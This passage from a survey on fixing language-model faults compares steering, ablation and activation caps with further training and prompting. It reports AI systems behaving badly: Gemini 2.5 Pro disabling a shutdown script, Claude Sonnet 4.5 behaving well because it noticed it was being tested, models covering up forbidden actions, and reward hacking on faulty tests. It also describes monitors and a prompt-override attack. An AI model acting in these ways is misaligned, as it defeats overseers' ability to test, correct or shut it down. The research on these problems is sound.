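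The model therefore probably does not use those dimensions to carry, although later layers could have compensated for the loss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that training had linked two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with and without a carry and another that shifts the answer by ten. They used the same method to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb, although a competent model of English would not use gender to choose between them.

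It matters that they removed both dimensions. In the tiny network, removing only v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 0, as if the network depended on v. Removing both h₁ and h₂ leaves the output at 1.

Another warning sign is that copying part of an activation has a larger effect than copying all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied how Qwen2.5-0.5B judges movie reviews. Just before the output, copying one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire activation. The effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so copying the rest of the activation must move the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the whole effect.

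Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, instead of training it to produce ever larger effects. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation alongside that of any trained direction, which takes only a few extra runs. If copying the whole activation has no effect, the trained direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that location.

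*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) advises treating discovered circuits as "intervention handles" until researchers rule out other explanations. *Parasite Features* and these other results fit that advice. A handle may be all a company needs, but without a sound explanation of why a fix works, the company has to rely entirely on the range of situations its tests cover.

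### Good estimates and poor choices

Before testing a fix, researchers have to choose one, often by estimating the average effect of each option. Erramilli shows that accurate estimates can still lead to poor choices. In GPT-2's name task, the aim was to lower the right name's lead by a set amount t, such as one logit, by ablating the same attention heads on every prompt. The loss was the average distance from that target:

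loss = average of |effect − t|

Suppose t = 1. One set of heads lowers the lead by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is 1, but its loss is also 1 because it misses the target by 1 on every prompt. Another set lowers the lead by 0.8 on every prompt, so its loss is 0.2. A researcher who compared only average effects would choose the first set, even though its loss is higher.

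Accounting for interactions between groups of heads reduced the error in estimated average effects by 19%, but it lowered the loss of the chosen ablations by only 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from noise. Even choosing by each option's exact average effect on the test prompts found the best option in only 3 of 30 cases.

Choosing ablations by estimating the loss directly worked better than choosing them by average effect. With a target of one logit, the loss was 18.5% lower than with ablations chosen by average effect, and 10.9% lower than with no ablation. With a target of half a logit, direct estimation still beat average effect, but the loss was 46% higher than with no ablation. Comparing only the two selection methods would have made a harmful change look like an improvement.

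No company would want to weaken a correct answer by exactly one logit, and GPT-2 is a very old model. But choosing by direct estimates of loss also worked better in Qwen2.5-7B, where it lowered the loss by 8.9% compared with choosing by average effect. The underlying problem also affects real fixes. For example, Tan and colleagues' steering vectors could have a good average effect while backfiring on almost half the questions.

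Counting failures also treats them as equally serious. In another of Erramilli's tests, a score based on a Qwen model's activations perfectly separated authorized from unauthorized requests, but a safety system could block or review only a fifth of the requests. Multiplying the score by each request's severity made the separation slightly worse but reduced the average loss from 3.33 to 2.16. The loss fell because the system gave unauthorized deletions priority over unauthorized reads. Similarly, a fix that breaks only a few answers could still be unacceptable if those answers matter most.

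### Testing and proof

When a company says it has verified a software patch or a change to a model, it usually means that the change passed its tests. For code, a stronger option is to prove that the program meets a specification. The argument about the leftmost differing digit is a small proof of this kind, for a specification limited to positive decimals.

Many model behaviors have no such specification. For example, nobody has defined a harmful request precisely enough to cover every possible prompt. Even when the task is well defined, a proof must account for an enormous number of inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different four-token prompts.

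In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task small enough to check completely. They trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP block. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy.

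The researchers then used interpretability to find shorter proofs. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Using parts of this explanation, the researchers could avoid checking every input separately.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
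| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each pathway through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees in the last two rows are lower, although the models are the same. The explanation leaves out small contributions that look like noise, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. For example, ten contributions of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify the growth of these errors as a key obstacle. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed almost no accuracy.

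Researchers have since proved similar guarantees for models that do modular addition (in which numbers wrap around as on a clock) and related algebraic operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that people have had to write each one by hand.

Another approach uses software that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every small change to a given image. Testing only a sample of these changes cannot guarantee this. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both kinds of proof still work only on small models.

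Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this approach to language models, but only one layer at a time. They calculated how far the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could be from the real activation when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In GPT-2, this gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind lowered its guaranteed maximum error by about 90%.

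Even after retraining, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of single-synonym replacements. A fix that switches off particular features could therefore miss the same failure in a reworded sentence. The proofs also cover only how accurately the SAE represents one layer, because the software cannot yet trace wording changes through a whole language model to its answer.

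Conditional interventions offer a simpler guarantee. If an activation cap never takes effect while the model writes a response, that response is identical to the one the original model would write with the same random sampling. A company can record when the cap takes effect and check those responses for side effects, but it still needs testing to estimate how often the cap will take effect on new inputs.

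## Choosing between an internal intervention and further training

Researchers can use the same tests to check whether an intervention works and whether it works better than the alternatives. Companies usually correct a language model by training it further, so changing its internals is worthwhile only if it offers something that training does not. A third option, rewriting the prompt, takes fewer resources than either, and researchers have found it surprisingly hard to outperform.

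### The case for intervening

An intervention can start from very little data. Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions from 256 instructions, and GPT-6 Astra computed its looping direction from four pairs of short texts.

Steering is also easy to reverse. An operator can set its strength to zero or turn it off for one kind of request. A company can undo training by restoring the old weights, but it also loses everything else the model learned in the same round unless it kept the change in a separate adapter.

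Interventions have the clearest advantage when the fault can't be detected from the training data. In Marks and colleagues' SHIFT experiment, for example, gender and profession always coincided in the training data, so more of the same data would not have helped. But a person who read the features could tell the gender features from the profession features.

Tests can also miss a fault if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Further training on the original tests would have had nothing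 to correct, because the model was already passing them.

### The case for training

Later layers can restore much of what an internal intervention removes. Further training accounts for this because the error is measured at the model's output, so the gradients include the effects of those layers.

Further training can also make small changes to many parts of a model at once, without anyone having to find those parts first. This suits faults spread over many layers, like Phi-4's sign errors. Training can also teach a model something new, whereas most internal interventions only remove an obstacle or strengthen something already there. For example, Astra's editing helped Qwen stop looping but did almost nothing for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped.

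Training examples also outlast the model. A company can reuse them on its next version, but a vector or a list of neurons belongs to one set of weights. Even within the same model, later training can undo an edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) measures how much of the effect is left:

P = (R_base − R_ft) / (R_base − R_steer)

Here R is the rate of a behavior in the original model (base), after the edit (steer) and after further fine-tuning (ft). If an edit lowers the rate from 90% to 10% and later fine-tuning raises it to 70%, then P = 20/80 = 0.25, so a quarter of the reduction remains. A second measure tracks how far fine-tuning has reversed the edit in the weights. The two measures can disagree. The paper's subtitle, *Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal*, describes a behavior that returns while the edit stays in place, which a company would not detect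 by checking only the edited weights.

Training also has side effects, and they are sometimes large. In *RESCUE*, LoRA lowered Llama's mathematics score by 23 points. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which method does better.

### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tested methods for making a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. The tests covered two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from lists of SAE features. Methods that needed training data had up to 144 examples per concept.

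A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gets no credit for repeating the concept in a useless answer.

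The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect detection would score 1.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
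| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting and fine-tuning scored far above SAE features. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept, and it was the only steering method to come close to fine-tuning. But LoReFT, the best of the fine-tuning methods, trains an edit to the model's activations rather than its weights. The results are therefore stronger evidence for learning a change from examples instead of selecting it from an SAE's dictionary than for changing weights instead of activations.

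The last two rows show that detecting a concept and steering a model to produce it are different abilities. Choosing SAE features with training data improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The difference between averages detected concepts slightly better than prompting did but steered much worse.

AxBench is only indirect evidence about repairs, because it tests adding a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge to an answer rather than correcting a mistake while leaving right answers alone. Its overall score also does not cover side effects such as lost knowledge. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the automatically written labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

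Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured how well its activity predicted each tag, then kept the 50 best matches per site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

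At several sites, these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This big improvement held up in a layer the researchers had not used to develop the method. But the LoRA score came from the old labels. Prompting scored higher with the new ones, perhaps because the topics were simpler, and LoRA might have too.

Jørgensen and Hansen's task was also easier than a repair, because they looked for features that matched some tag well and could skip any topic for which the SAE had no good feature. A company that needs to correct a particular fault cannot skip it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

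Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It published negative results in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda and colleagues report that the team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Unlearning results were also poor. The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but recommends building a dataset instead when researchers already know what they want to study.

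### Steering vectors trained on preferences

Wu and others from the AxBench team then improved the training of steering vectors. Their method, RePS, is the subject of Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary answer y and an answer y* that includes the concept. With the vector added, training increases

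β · (1/|y*|) log p(y* | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. This makes y* more likely relative to y. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y* much less likely than y, so training works harder on concepts the model would otherwise avoid. A second term does the reverse. It removes any positive component along the vector and trains the model to prefer y. The same vector therefore learns both to produce the concept and to suppress it.

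The table gives AxBench scores for four models. The two Gemma-2 columns are for layer 20, and "standard" means training to imitate y* alone.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Steering vector, standard | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
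| LoRA, standard | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |

In each of these columns, the RePS vector reached 82–83% of the prompting score. The best steering method in the original AxBench reached only 59% in the same layer of Gemma-2-9B. The vector also beat LoRA in the three larger models. This is the best evidence that a small change to activations can outperform a larger change to weights, although Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that more thorough tuning might have helped LoRA. The choice of layer still mattered a lot, since the vector scored only 0.624 in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

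Suppressing a concept is closer to fixing an unwanted behavior. Prompting again did best in normal use, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for the RePS vector in the 27-billion-parameter model. The order reversed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In a test with 20 rules about how to write, the vector scored 0.734 and prompting at most 0.275. Larger models were easier to attack this way because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Users cannot directly change a vector. The test did not include fine-tuning, so it shows an advantage only over prompting.

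RePS lacks some of what makes interventions attractive, though, and in practice it is a very small form of training. It requires 72 pairs of answers per concept, gradient descent and a long search for good settings, and it can be used without understanding why the model behaves as it does.

### Comparisons that include side effects

A larger comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), also measures the damage each method does. It tested 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the two Gemma-2 models. It measured how clearly each answer expressed a concept, then checked fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Each side effect is the original model's score minus the steered model's, so a positive number means damage.

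The study varied the steering strength instead of comparing every method at a single setting, where a weak intervention can look safe simply because it does very little. In both models, no activation steering method expressed concepts more clearly than prompting without also causing more damage overall. One learned method raised the concept score in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2 but caused an average normalized loss of 0.12 across the other measures.

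Unlike prompting, however, steering has an adjustable strength, and raising it could produce higher concept scores than prompting did. Methods that learned their intervention usually did less damage for the same effect than methods that did not. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often still produced the concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A company that tested a fix only in English could miss this decline.

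*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studies how steering toward one behavior affects others, across 67 behaviors in three open models. The effects were often lopsided, so that steering toward behavior A could strengthen B while steering toward B weakened A. Similarity between the two steering directions cannot explain this asymmetry because it is the same both ways, and it accounted for at most 23% of the variation. Before steering, the researchers could still forecast which behaviors would strengthen and which would weaken. This might let a company rule out the worst candidate interventions early.

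Side effects also depend on which behavior a company is trying to change. *SteeringSafety* (2025) scores methods by dividing the intended effect by the unintended ones. Two methods scored between 4.6 and 9.7 for refusal, while the best score for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B was 1.76. A weak method can still score well, since one scored above 7 for social bias in two models but barely changed the bias. Steering only under certain conditions often reduced the side effects while keeping the intended effect, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues and Meek and colleagues found with activation capping.

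### Using internals to guide training

Researchers can also intervene during training so that a model learns the intended behavior from imperfect data. This became more urgent in 2025, when researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, in which researchers find directions for concepts they don't want the model to use, then remove those directions from its activations throughout fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction in the same way, but from the activations of a finished model.

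This changes what the model can learn as well as what it computes. If v is the removed direction and g is the gradient at the altered activation, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

g − (v·g)v

If v = (1, 0, 0) and g = (2, 1, 0), the ablation removes the part of g along v and leaves (0, 1, 0). Increasing the activation along v would not improve the model's answers, so training does not reinforce it. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the ablation.

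In experiments, removing concept directions during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Nanda and colleagues use this method as an example of research aimed at a well-defined task. It resembles SHIFT's last step, which retrained the classifier with the gender features switched off. The main risk is that the model could learn the same concept along a direction that nobody removed, or in a layer after the ablation.

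Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, combined an internal intervention with training. They computed a "persona vector" for a character trait, such as sycophancy, by taking the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtracting its average activations when it doesn't. They then added the vector for a bad trait during training, so that the model would not need to develop the trait to match the data.

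In a toy example, a model's reading along v is 1 on every input, and training on flawed data raises it to 4 on half of them. Steering with −3 after training returns those inputs to 1 but also lowers the other half to −2. If researchers instead add 3 during training on the flawed examples, the reading is already 4, so the model has nothing to learn along v. Once they remove the vector, the reading is 1 on every input. The strength also matters, because adding 6 would raise the reading to 7, and the model would learn to lower it by 3. Removing the vector would then leave the reading at −2.

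Chen and colleagues found that steering after training also reduced the traits, but tended to harm general ability more than steering during training did. Steering during training is more precise in this case because it keeps the unwanted change out of the weights. However, it only works if someone suspects the trait before training starts, and it cannot help with a model that has already learned the trait.

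OpenAI's 2025 research on persona features combined diagnosis with ordinary training. OpenAI compared a model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment, and found that one feature, which it linked to a toxic persona, had a particularly strong influence. Strengthening this feature produced misaligned answers, and weakening it made them less common. Yet a small amount of further training on good examples was enough to correct the model, so OpenAI did not need to keep altering activations.

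The correction came from training on good examples, which a company could have tried without the internal analysis. The analysis added a testable explanation of why bad code led to bad answers on other subjects. It also identified a feature to watch in later training, which might reveal the problem before anyone thinks of the right test question.

### How laboratories use these methods

Nanda and colleagues describe a change of strategy at Google DeepMind. The team now picks a specific problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and starts with the simplest method that might work. It no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks.

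In one of their examples, a change to the prompt fixed the behavior without training or an internal intervention. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment and had been told that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, the model always complied. Searching for a shutdown-resistance direction would have taken longer, and steering along it might have suppressed the behavior without revealing that the instructions were the problem.

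Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is catching misaligned behavior that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. This has become more pressing because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another priority is finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, following incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

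Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Lindsey reports that the company bases monitors in production on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. This use fits the AxBench results, where internal directions were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. A monitor only reads the activations, so it has no direct side effects on answers.

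Interventions still help researchers test explanations. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together stopped attention heads from attending to the right answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

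A company might prefer the model to decline openly when a user intends harm, rather than give a wrong answer or a helpful one. An intervention that only restores the correct answers, however impressive, would not achieve this. Weakening a refusal feature could also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

Neither this experiment nor the one on Sonnet 4.5 corrected a fault in a model in public use. The first tested an explanation, and the second made an evaluation more informative. Lindsey reports one production use, monitoring, which can catch a failure but doesn't remove its cause. Companies may still find more uses for interventions. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's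 work on neurons.

### When each route makes sense

A clearer prompt is worth trying first, because it takes almost no effort and can show whether the model simply misunderstood the task. Prompting is a poor choice when users have a reason to override the prompt.

After that, the choice depends mostly on what the company knows about the failure. Training is usually better if the company can easily produce correct examples in many different forms. For decimal comparisons, a short program can generate millions of pairs with the right answers, along with version numbers and dates that need to be treated differently, so an intervention's ability to work from little data offers almost no advantage. Training is also better when the model lacks the ability altogether, when the cause is spread over many layers, or when the company will need the same correction in its next model.

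An intervention is more promising when the model already has the right ability and something identifiable interferes with it. The direction has to represent the fault itself, as Astra's looping direction did, rather than one possible answer, as the sign direction did. It also helps if the intervention can stay inactive most of the time. If a company discovers a dangerous behavior, an activation cap could limit the harm while the company prepares a training run.

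A company dealing with reward hacking might want both an internal intervention and further training. Training Qwen3.5-27B to pass Meek and colleagues' faulty tests would have rewarded cheating. Activation capping reduced the cheating without anyone repairing the tests first. Once the company had found and corrected the faulty tests, it could train on them safely and might no longer need the cap.
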